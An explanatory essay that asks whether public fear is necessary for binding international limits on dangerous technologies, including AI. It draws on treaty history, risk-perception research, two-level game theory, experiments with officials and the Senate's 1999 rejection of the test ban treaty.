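# Is Public Fear Needed for International Agreement on Dangerous Technologies?

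## What does it mean to say that a treaty needs public fear?

States have accepted legal limits on several dangerous technologies. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of arms, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All three contain binding limits, meaning legal duties between states that restrict what they may build, test, hold, emit or use. Declarations of principles, hotlines and duties to notify neighbours of an accident are not binding limits in this sense. States have not yet agreed to a binding limit on how capable an AI system a company or a state may build.

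Many people who want such a limit expect it to come only after something terrible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalled the head of an AI company telling him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". NDTV reported the remark in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Because the remark is second-hand and the executive is anonymous, it is evidence that the view circulates at the top of the industry, but little evidence that it is right.

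*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, gives a more careful version of the argument. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments and companies to ignore, and that an AI crisis could open a brief opportunity. They do not welcome a crisis, and they accept that many crises change nothing. The historian Timothy Garton Ash found even this too hopeful. In his Guardian column *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), he doubted that one disaster would be enough, since it would hurt some countries and companies more than others while all of them went on competing for profit and power.

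Strictly, these claims are about disasters rather than public fear. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a crisis that shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and changes how leaders weigh costs against benefits. All of that could happen among ministers and central bankers while most citizens paid no attention. To conclude that an AI treaty needs a frightened public because it needs a crisis, we must also assume that the disaster would frighten people and that their fear would move governments to act. Either assumption could be wrong. People can also become frightened without a disaster.

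### Fear, concern, salience and nearness

In this debate, "fear" can mean at least four things. The first is the emotion, which tends to show in behaviour such as avoiding the hazard, hoarding, marching or losing sleep. The second is concern stated to a pollster, which people express in answer to someone else's question and without having to act on it. The third is salience, or how much attention an issue gets and how much weight people give it against other issues. The fourth is the belief that the danger is near. A voter may tell a pollster that she is very concerned about AI, yet choose her candidate on housing costs and assume that any catastrophe will happen in her grandchildren's lifetime.

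An episode in September 2026 shows how easy these are to confuse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning that drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. The view count measures attention, but not how many viewers felt afraid or were still thinking about AI a month later. Coxon also said that the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028. A reader could reject that claim about how near the danger is and still worry.

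It matters just as much whose fear it is. Public fear is widespread worry about a hazard among ordinary citizens, as seen in polls, protest or behaviour. Elite fear is worry among leaders, officials and the experts who advise them, whether or not the public shares it. The same article quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and his colleague Samuel Marks, who said that senior employees at AI developers are generally the more worried ones. Advisers could pass this kind of worry on to a president without any change in the polls.

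Researchers at Chatham House, writing about nuclear weapons, draw a similar distinction between public salience and political salience, which is the importance policymakers attach to an issue. They add that voters press leaders and leaders also shape what voters believe, as when the Indian and Pakistani governments presented nuclear weapons to their publics as a necessary part of national security. Dread in a leader's diary is therefore not enough to show that the public was afraid, and a historian who does find public fear still has to ask who stirred it up.

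### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

If public fear is *necessary* for binding limits, states never agree to them without it. A single clear case of a binding limit on a hazard that worried few ordinary citizens at the time would refute this. Fear that produced no treaty, even after decades of protest, would not be evidence against it. According to a footnote in *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007), a necessary factor will be present in every successful agreement but may also be present in failures, because something else may have been missing.

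To claim that fear is *sufficient* is to claim that it brings about a binding limit without help from anything else. A case in which the public was widely and lastingly afraid but governments agreed on nothing would refute this. The claim also needs a deadline. Garton Ash counts a quarter of a century between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry into force, and if every fear is allowed that long to produce a limit, the claim is very hard to refute.

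Calling public fear *helpful* means that it makes limits on a technology more likely, earlier, or stricter. No single case can refute that claim. Refuting it would require comparing similar dangers, some that frightened the public and some that didn't, and finding that limits came about as often and as quickly in both groups. For an individual treaty, negotiation records can sometimes show whether leaders were responding to pressure or had already made up their minds.

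Most advocates of AI limits seem to have a narrower claim of necessity in mind. Wilkinson and colleagues are writing about a technology in which the United States and China each want the lead and private investment far exceeds what governments can spend. If the claim is only that a treaty needs public fear under those conditions, its supporters can dismiss a treaty reached without public fear on a substance that nobody much wanted. A stronger counterexample would be a treaty reached without public fear on something that rival powers prized.

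### How states make a treaty, and where citizens come in

A treaty starts when a government, a United Nations body or a group of scientists proposes that states limit something. Often nothing more happens. Dimitrov and colleagues think the process begins in earnest when states enter organised talks, and they do not count a press release from one party as a serious effort.

Diplomats negotiate the text of a treaty and then adopt it. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the treaty's form and content. States then sign the treaty, but signing is usually not the final step. If the treaty requires ratification, a signature does not yet bind the state, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the official copies of several nuclear treaties. The signature expresses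 the state's willingness to continue the process and obliges it to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Ratification is the domestic step by which a state accepts a signed treaty as law. It often involves a vote in parliament, but practice varies. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), the decision to join a human rights treaty may rest with parliament, the senate, the crown, the head of state or government, or some combination of these. The treaty then enters into force, meaning it becomes legally binding, typically once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it.

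Verification is how parties check that others keep the agreement, through inspections, satellite pictures and exchanges of data. It takes place after the treaty takes effect, but states have to design it during the negotiation, and a treaty can fail at that stage. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

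Citizens have the best chance of influencing a treaty when it is proposed, signed and ratified. At the proposal stage, campaigns and newspapers can press governments to consider an issue they would rather ignore. At signature, a leader has to decide in public. The Chatham House researchers credit a campaign about the health effects of nuclear testing with a major role in persuading President Kennedy to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The campaign drew on a survey of more than 320,000 milk teeth from children in St Louis, which found dangerous levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. At ratification, citizens can press individual legislators. An interviewee told the same researchers of a US senator who changed his position on the later Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the advice of his church minister.

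Legislators can also block agreements that diplomats have reached. After the Second World War, the US Congress would not approve the Havana Charter, a trade agreement, so its rules on business competition never took effect. Citizens have much less influence over negotiation and verification, where officials and technicians work on the details, although negotiators know roughly what their legislature will accept. Most of these ways for the public to influence a treaty exist only where leaders answer to voters.

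### Four positions

One view is that fear is needed to overcome inertia. Governments and companies gain from continuing with a dangerous technology, the harm from a disaster is distant and uncertain, and rivals will not accept restraint until continuing looks worse than stopping. Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar argument about crisis rather than fear.

Others hold that experts and leaders can secure a treaty without public fear. Scientists who agree on a danger can persuade several governments at once, and officials can build institutions without waiting for a scare. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served in the process around the United Nations advisory body on AI, lean this way. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they want a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies to start on an international AI agency now, though they also call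 public concern a resource that governments should use before it dissipates.

Others argue that agreement depends on interests and verification, and that fear is incidental. On this view, states restrain themselves when each gains from the others' restraint and can check on it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports an argument that the shock of the atomic bomb did not save the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to this argument, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

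Finally, some think that fear backfires. Frightened people may want their own side to have the dangerous technology first, or may decide that nothing can be done and stop listening. The Chatham House researchers cite Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which drew attention back to nuclear weapons, as an example of how such attention can make people more favourable to having them. At other times, they note, it has raised demand for arms control.

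These views overlap more than their holders tend to admit. Someone who thinks interests decide whether a treaty is made can grant that fear helps to get it through a reluctant senate. The interests view also has a weakness, because "mutual vulnerability" describes two governments with good reason to fear each other's weapons. If their leaders felt that fear, it was part of what made the bargain attractive, and only *public* fear was incidental. On AI, the inertia view and the backfire view may even describe the same people. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the race for superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans in nearly every field, offers the winner a great prize and threatens the loser with ruin. Someone who fears both the technology and a rival therefore has reasons both to stop and to go faster.

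### The trap in the evidence

These positions are hard to test against history because scholars and journalists study famous treaties and famous disasters. They overlook treaties that states agreed to quietly and public scares that produced no treaty.

This can mislead badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that over a century, 90 of the dangers that crossed borders frightened the public and 200 did not.

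| | Binding limit | No binding limit | Share with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger frightened the public | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| Danger did not | 20 | 180 | 10% |

In this imaginary century, fear makes no difference. But a historian who picks the ten best-known treaties will probably pick the nine that followed a fright and perhaps one of the quiet ones, because frights help make treaties well known. The historian will then conclude that fear came before 90% of treaties, without having counted the other 19 quiet treaties or the 81 frights that led to no treaty.

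Dimitrov and colleagues found the same fault in their own field. They wrote that most comparative research on how international agreements arise covered only the successes and so had "no control groups". In such research, a condition that is present nearly everywhere will look like a requirement. Their example is the epistemic community, a network of experts with shared knowledge and policy aims who advise several governments. Scholars had called these networks critical to environmental treaties, yet the networks were just as active on coral reefs, for which states had not even opened formal talks. It is easy to make the same mistake about public worry. Some part of the public is uneasy about almost every new technology, so anyone who looks for unease before a treaty will find it.

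As a remedy, they propose studying failures too, with a rule to keep the list finite. The lack of a world treaty on street litter, for example, needs no explanation. A missing agreement is informative if states stood to gain from one and at least one other condition favoured it, such as pressure from campaigners or the backing of a dominant power. Forests met that test: by 2007, governments had been negotiating for about fifteen years without producing a binding convention.

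The Chatham House paper on AI cannot show whether a crisis is necessary, because it includes no quiet cases. Its three case studies, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, all begin with a crisis. They can help show whether a crisis is sufficient, because the responses differed and Wilkinson and colleagues treat the one to COVID-19 partly as a cautionary tale. The best-known results, the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks, were not treaties.

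Nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone depletion, climate change, reactor accidents and pandemics allow a fairer comparison because they differ enough in how much they frightened people and in what states later agreed to. But all six are too well known to represent forgotten treaties.

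## Why do some dangers frighten people more than others?

The number of people a hazard kills is a poor guide to how much the public fears it. Psychologists began to measure this gap in the 1970s, and much of the early work came from Decision Research, a group in Eugene, Oregon. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) first asked whether people know how common different causes of death are. In one experiment, they gave volunteers a list of 41 causes, told them that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the deaths from each of the others. These are some of the results, averaged using the geometric mean to limit the effect of wild guesses.

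| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The volunteers overestimated the death tolls of causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated those of more common causes. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones of similar frequency. For example, they thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when in fact suicide killed more.

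To explain the second error, Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described it a few years earlier. The team went through 184 days of the Eugene newspaper and found that it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, and diabetes deaths not at all. The number of reports predicted the errors in these estimates better than any other single measure they tried. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already find gripping. When the researchers explained the bias to new volunteers and asked them to avoid it, the volunteers' answers were no better.

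### Dread and unfamiliarity

Someone can overestimate tornado deaths without being afraid of tornadoes. To measure something closer to fear, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to judge the overall risk of 30 activities and technologies, and then rate each one on nine qualities. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills many at once and whether scientists understand it.

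A hazard that scored high on one quality tended to score high on several others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that account for most of this overlap. In later work with more hazards and more qualities, two scores accounted for most of it. One is dread, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their harm.

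In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) used the two scores to map 81 hazards. Reactor accidents scored high on both, while bicycles and swimming pools scored low on both. Handguns were dreaded but familiar, and microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not much dreaded. Dread was the score linked to political demands. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced through strict regulation.

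Slovic also compared how lay people and experts ranked the original 30 hazards. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of college students both put nuclear power first. Members of a local business and service club put it eighth. Experts in risk assessment put it 20th and motor vehicles first. The experts ranked X-rays higher than the League members did, at seventh rather than 22nd.

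The experts and lay people meant different things by "risk". The experts' rankings followed annual deaths, while lay people also considered how bad things could get and whether they had any say. The disagreement does not seem to come from the public having its facts wrong, because the students and League members did not think nuclear power killed many people in an ordinary year, and the experts also rated it involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The samples were small, with only 15 experts and lay groups from a single town, so the exact ranks matter less than the difference in meaning.

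### Why bigger numbers do not bring equally bigger fears

Even if catastrophic potential adds to dread, the worst imaginable disasters may not frighten people most, because feeling tends to lag behind the number of victims. This tendency is called psychic numbing. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites an experiment in which people treated a war with eight times the death toll of another as only twice its size.

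Suppose the felt size of a disaster grows as some power *b* of the number of deaths. If a disaster with eight times as many deaths feels twice as large, then 8^*b* = 2 and *b* is one third. A war that killed a thousand times as many people would then feel only ten times as large. A single experiment cannot show that this rule holds up to human extinction, but it does suggest that campaigners gain little by citing an even larger death toll when the toll is already enormous.

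### Experience and description

People learn about some dangers from experience and about others only from being told. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, argues that experience is more effective at making people worry, and that this is why global warming did not scare most people. She holds that people have a fast system that works by association and feeling, and a slow one that works by rules and calculation. When the two disagree, people usually follow their feelings. Climate scientists had statistics and, in some cases, first-hand knowledge of melting ice, while most citizens had only an abstract account of harm several decades away.

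In one of the experiments she reports, people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck won $9. In the other, 45 cards won $10 and five won nothing, so a draw from either deck was worth $9 on average. Among people who saw a full description of both decks, 72% chose the safe one, compared with 24% of those who learned about the decks by drawing sample cards. People who learn this way give the most weight to recent draws, and because the cards that won nothing were rare, they often hadn't drawn one recently.

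This result does not fit easily with a simple reading of Weber's argument, because the people who had only a description were more cautious. Her vaccination example shows the same pattern. Parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccine may refuse it, while doctors who have seen thousands of uneventful injections recommend it. In both cases, a long run of experience in which nothing goes wrong reduces worry. When a danger has never materialised, the whole public is like someone who has not yet drawn a blank card but has been told by an expert that the deck contains some.

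Weber adds that when a rare event happens, people give it far more weight than its probability justifies, because it is recent. If so, concern about rare disasters should stay low for years, jump after one happens, and then fade.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, discusses research on people who live on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. He concludes that small hazards can set an upper bound on what people think possible. This is a problem for anyone who hopes for a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable, because people may prepare only for a repeat of the small event.

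Weber's claim that few people could experience climate change also needs qualification. Dialogue Earth's *The psychology of climate change* reports a Michigan survey in which just over a quarter of residents said they had experienced global warming, most often as a change in the seasons. What people count as experience depends partly on what they have learned to look for.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

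In a "tragedy of the commons", users of a shared resource such as a fishery each take too much and ruin it. Societies can learn from such losses and organise to prevent more. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, describes a different problem, in which people neglect catastrophes so rare that nobody has learned from one. He gives three reasons for this neglect.

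The first is unavailability, since no example comes to mind. The second is mass numbing, his term for the weak response to very large numbers of victims. The third is underdeterrence, which concerns people who create risks rather than people who fear them. Normally the prospect of paying for damage makes companies and officials careful. In *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (2010), slides for a conference of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Wiener noted that a firm that expects a bailout has less reason to be careful. He added that a catastrophe may wipe out institutions, so that nobody would be left to impose punishment or collect damages.

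For these reasons, Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for governments to act early than scientific uncertainty, the reason advocates of precaution often give. Many ordinary risks are uncertain too, but with those a society can try something, see what goes wrong and correct it. After a catastrophe that destroys the society, there may be no second attempt.

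He does not think this justifies every precaution. As the probabilities get smaller, the number of imaginable disasters grows, and no government can guard against them all. A measure against one catastrophe can also make another more likely.

Wiener also argues that the public worries more than experts about unusual but memorable risks, and he expects the reverse for extreme risks that have no precedent. If so, anyone who waits for public fear before limiting a technology that poses such a risk may wait until after the disaster. Earlier limits would have to come from fear among elites, or from officials who plan for dangers they have never seen. NASA planned for such a danger when it quarantined the first astronauts back from the Moon in case they carried unknown organisms, though the quarantine required no agreement with a rival state.

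### Nuclear war as a neglected danger

Nuclear war should be a hard case for Wiener, because almost everyone knows that cities have suffered nuclear attack. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at Nottingham, argues that the risk has become neglected anyway. He thinks the annual chance of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. If it stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one war over *n* years would be 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 4% in a president's four-year term, 63% in a century and 95% in three centuries. Each government could then reasonably expect to leave office before a war, even though one would be almost certain in the long run. This calculation assumes that the annual risk never changes, but Rendall wants governments to reduce it.

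The surveys he collects suggest that many people do not feel safe from nuclear war. Americans surveyed in 2018 put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetime at close to 50%. In Russian polls from 2015 to 2018, between 75% and 80% agreed that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction. In the 1980s, 44% of a group of students in New Hampshire put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or higher, but only 12% did anything about the arms race. When researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was in the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

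These people could easily imagine the danger, at least when a pollster raised it, but it was not prominent in their minds and did not seem near. Many also doubted that disarmament was feasible. This lack of concern can be hard to see in polls. In a European survey that Rendall mentions, 80% agreed at least partly that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, but 39% agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about it. Psychology may not fully explain this. Rendall points out that people alive now benefit from nuclear deterrence while much of the expected harm falls on later generations, so neglecting the risk may partly serve their interests.

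### Fear of things that have never happened

But people do fear disasters without precedent. Lay people rated nuclear power as dreadful before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Gene-splicing caused alarm in the 1970s although it had hurt nobody. Molecular biologists had paused some of their own experiments as a precaution against hypothetical dangers. Scarier scenarios received more publicity, and critics eventually vilified the scientists who had called for restraint.

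People can easily picture a danger even if it has never happened. They could imagine a reactor disaster by drawing on images of the bomb, and fiction or an expert's warning can also supply a picture. *The Five Neglects* describes an experiment by Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was one in 100,000 for some students and one in a million for others. When the description of the cancer was plain, students would pay more to remove the larger risk. The experimenters also gave some students a gruesome description, only a few sentences long but enough to provoke strong emotion, to show that such emotion makes people focus on the outcome and neglect its probability.

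Such pictures can also spread from person to person. Kuran and Sunstein, in *Availability cascades*, describe how people adopt a belief about a risk partly because others seem to hold it and partly to keep their approval. Activists whom they call "availability entrepreneurs" try to start this process. Kuran and Sunstein say the results are sometimes beneficial and sometimes harmful. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, also use social and cultural processes to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern.

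The objection therefore refutes any claim that public fear requires a disaster. It is compatible with Wiener's weaker point that, without a disaster, somebody has to keep supplying the images. Images also narrow what people are afraid of. Yudkowsky recounts a study in which forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than other forecasters gave to a break for any reason. The first cannot be more likely than the second, which includes it, but the added detail made it more believable. A film about one kind of catastrophe may likewise create support for guarding against that catastrophe and little else.

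### Where AI falls on the map

Advanced AI has many of the qualities that put nuclear power in the most feared corner of Slovic's map. It is new, its inner workings are hard to observe even for its developers, and the risk from a system that escaped human control would be involuntary, uncontrollable and possibly fatal to everyone. But "AI" also refers to chatbots that people choose to use, often every day and usually without visible harm, which would put it nearer to bicycles on the map. Someone asked to rate "AI" on a dread scale has to average the two, so a middling score could hide strong dread of losing control. Daily use also gives people a long run of uneventful experience, like the samplers in Weber's experiment who had not drawn a blank. If that experience also reassures them about far more capable systems, familiarity with today's products could make them less afraid of the larger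 danger.

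## How does public fear reach the people who negotiate treaties?

When a hazard frightens people, their fear can reach treaty-makers through elections, protests and pressure on legislators. Leaders can also become afraid themselves, sometimes because of briefings that the public never sees. Citizens can press another country's government too, usually through the demands their own government makes.

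Protest is the most visible of these routes, but it has reached few governments. Perkovich and Acton (2010) note in *The Role of the Public* that popular movements on nuclear weapons have arisen mainly in the United Kingdom, the United States and continental Europe, and that some important nuclear-armed states do not allow independent movements. Protesters may therefore be able to press only one side in a negotiation between two rivals.

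### A negotiator at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) gives the best-known account of how domestic politics enters a negotiation. It describes a leader playing a game at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and legislators, party figures, officials and interest groups from home sit at the other. A deal has to satisfy both tables, and neither country can amend it at home without reopening the talks. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

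A stubborn legislature can help its negotiator get a better deal, but if it is too stubborn, no deal is possible. Suppose countries X and Y are willing to limit a weapon but disagree about how many inspections Y must admit each year. X's legislature will ratify a treaty with at least 30 inspections, and Y's will ratify one with at most 70, so any number from 30 to 70 would pass in both. If Y's legislature lowers its limit to 50, a deal is still possible and will probably suit Y better. If it lowers its limit to 20, no number is acceptable to both legislatures.

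Putnam argues that a win-set grows when people at home have more to lose from the lack of an agreement. Fear of the weapon should have this effect. If people in X are so afraid of it that their legislature would settle for 10 inspections, agreement becomes more likely, although Y can now hold out for fewer inspections. But if people in X are mainly afraid that Y will cheat, their legislature may demand 80 inspections and the talks will fail. A pollster who asked only whether people were worried would record the same answer in both cases.

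More public attention can also make agreement harder. Putnam observes that when an issue becomes politicised, groups that care less about reaching agreement often join the argument, which shrinks the win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified at home. He thinks this happened to both sides in the Panama Canal negotiations, and gives it as one reason why most professional diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson instead sought public support in 1919, touring the United States to promote the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate did not ratify it.

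Putnam's model also applies to countries that are not democracies, because he uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to approve a deal or carry it out. His examples include the Japanese military's special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A government may break a promise because it gains by doing so, or because it cannot get the promise approved at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Fear of involuntary defection can stop an agreement even when each side trusts the other's intentions. The United States is especially prone to involuntary defection because 34 of its 100 senators can block a treaty.

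Leaders sometimes find allies within the other side's domestic politics. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Each promise already had supporters inside the government that made it. American negotiators had invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Putnam expects less of this in arms talks, since few citizens complain that a treaty cuts the other side's arsenal too deeply. Pressure on a rival government through its own people is therefore likely to be weaker over weapons than over trade or economic policy.

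### Do officials follow public opinion?

Many scholars have doubted that public opinion has much influence on nuclear policy. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, tested this in an experiment with 103 members of the UK parliament and 826 government employees in policy roles (420 from the US and 406 from the UK).

Participants imagined being national security adviser to their president or prime minister. In one scenario, Iran attacked American or British bases with chemical weapons and killed at least 4,700 troops. The leader had to choose between a limited nuclear strike and a larger conventional one. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed it. The table shows the share of each group who said they were likely to recommend the nuclear strike.

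| Participants | Told that the public opposed it | Told that the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The differences were statistically significant for both groups of employees. The result for parliamentarians fell just short of significance (p = 0.054), probably because there were so few of them. Earlier experiments on conventional force found effects of a similar size, including a 16-point difference among members of Israel's parliament.

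Public opinion mattered less when the enemy had already used nuclear weapons. In a scenario where North Korea struck first, news of public support raised the share recommending nuclear retaliation by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant only among UK government employees. In a third scenario, participants who read that 82% of Indians favoured a nuclear strike on Pakistan were 13 to 25 points more likely to expect India's prime minister to want one. Officials apparently pay attention to a rival's public as well as their own, at least when the rival is a democracy.

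These results concern the use of nuclear weapons, so they offer only limited evidence about treaties. The employees came from an online survey platform, and few if any will ever advise a president in a crisis. They also received a clear and lopsided poll in an official memorandum, which real leaders seldom get. The researchers varied public support for a nuclear strike, not public fear, so their results show that officials may respond to a public that wants escalation as well as to one that wants restraint. The participants' own beliefs also mattered. Even when 81% of the public was in favour, about two-thirds of the parliamentarians did not say they were likely to recommend the strike.

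The most extensive evidence about treaties comes from an older source, Graham's (1989) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Politics of Failure*. Graham compared more than 500 American opinion surveys with government decisions on four arms-control initiatives between 1945 and 1980. He concluded that opinion influenced decisions at every stage, from getting an issue onto the agenda to carrying out the agreement, and criticised Putnam for leaving those two stages out of his model.

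Graham also estimated how much public support is needed to influence decisions. Below 50%, opinion rarely influenced decision-makers. A popular president could defy a majority of 50–59%, but opponents could then exploit his disagreement with the public. Support of 60–69% could overcome powerful officials, and support of 70–79% deterred opponents from challenging a decision. Support of 80% or more, he wrote, overcame all political opposition. Graham based these five bands on only four initiatives, and he thought the outcome also depended on how well each side understood opinion and communicated with voters. He also wrote that leaders usually mistake the views of a small, politically active group for those of the public. Fear can therefore be widespread without leaders recognizing it, and leaders can believe that the public is alarmed when only activists are.

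### Do leaders shape public opinion?

Leaders and experts can also influence public opinion, through signals known as elite cues. Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf studied these cues in a 2025 article on arms control, using a survey in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland and an experiment in the first two countries. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*, they argue that people know little about these treaties because the subject is so technical, and therefore rely on simple ideas about what a treaty does. They also argue that politicians and experts can change people's minds by building on those ideas.

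If they are right, high approval in a poll may not help a treaty much in a political fight. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary of another of the team's studies, between 84% and 88% of Americans supported arms-control talks with Russia and China, but they had limited knowledge of specific agreements. Herzog and Baron showed some of their 1,219 American participants official criticism of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Arguments about security and institutions increased opposition to the treaty, but the criticism had little effect on how participants felt about nuclear weapons themselves.

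John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks scholars exaggerate the power of leaders to create fear. His conference paper *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics* (2018) compares warnings to commercial products, most of which fail however well their makers promote them. Americans took up the fear of terrorism but not of genetically modified food, and many remained unmoved by warnings about global warming. He argues that when a warning succeeds, its audience was usually already disposed to respond. Once the public has adopted a fear, leaders gain more by catering to it than by trying to calm it.

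His main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem rose from zero the day before to 46% the day after, before any politician had time to persuade them. About 60% worried at first that they or a relative might become a victim. This fell to around 40% by the end of the year and stayed there for well over a decade, even though economic and other problems often displaced terrorism as a daily concern. The annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States was about one in four million during that time.

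Mueller and the Prague researchers can both be right, because Mueller writes about highly salient threats and the Prague researchers write about treaties that few people have studied. Graham's findings are harder to reconcile with the Prague team's. He found no evidence that opinions on arms control spread from elites to the general public, and he described mass attitudes as stable. But he agreed with the Prague team that people knew little about the details. Americans in his surveys were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of the negotiations to limit them.

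### The Senate and the test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear test explosions, but it can take effect only after 44 nuclear-capable states ratify it. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* reported that 26 had done so by October 1999. President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate two years earlier.

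Supporters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) thought they had the public behind them. The Arms Control Association's *White House, Key Senators Intensify Push for CTBT* reports a June 1999 poll in which 82% of Americans, including 80% of Republicans, wanted the United States to ratify the treaty. A coalition campaigning for the treaty had commissioned the poll, but it hired one Democratic and one Republican firm to conduct it. In the Congressional Record, a Democratic senator explains that he and several colleagues had encouraged the poll to show Republicans that the public "actually cares a lot about this issue". In remarks transcribed by the Acronym Institute, Senator Joseph Biden said the aim was to make clear that "there will be a price to pay".

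On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Daryl Kimball, who ran the coalition behind the poll, explains the defeat in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. For nearly two years Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it until President Clinton submitted two other agreements to the Senate. The White House was occupied with NATO expansion, Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo, and appointed nobody to coordinate the campaign for the treaty.

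Treaty opponents, led by Senator Jon Kyl, lobbied quietly, and by Kyl's account they had the 34 votes they needed by mid-September. Two weeks later the Republican leadership offered a vote at short notice. The Democrats accepted after securing a few more days, partly because they feared that the treaty would otherwise wait until at least 2001. When they saw that they would lose, 62 senators signed a letter supporting a delay, but postponement required unanimous consent, and a handful of opponents refused.

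Few Americans closely followed the Senate's vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In the Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood*, a survey that began two days after the vote, 49% of Americans were at all aware of it and 21% had heard a lot about it. Moore (1999), in *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle*, reports a Gallup poll taken a week later in which 26% knew the Senate had defeated the treaty and 8% had followed the arguments very closely.

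This makes low salience a plausible explanation, because a senator could vote against the wishes of most Americans without most of them finding out. The treaty got little attention in the Senate too. Richard Lugar, a Republican arms control specialist who voted no, said that many senators knew little about it and that even members of the national security committees had given it only marginal attention.

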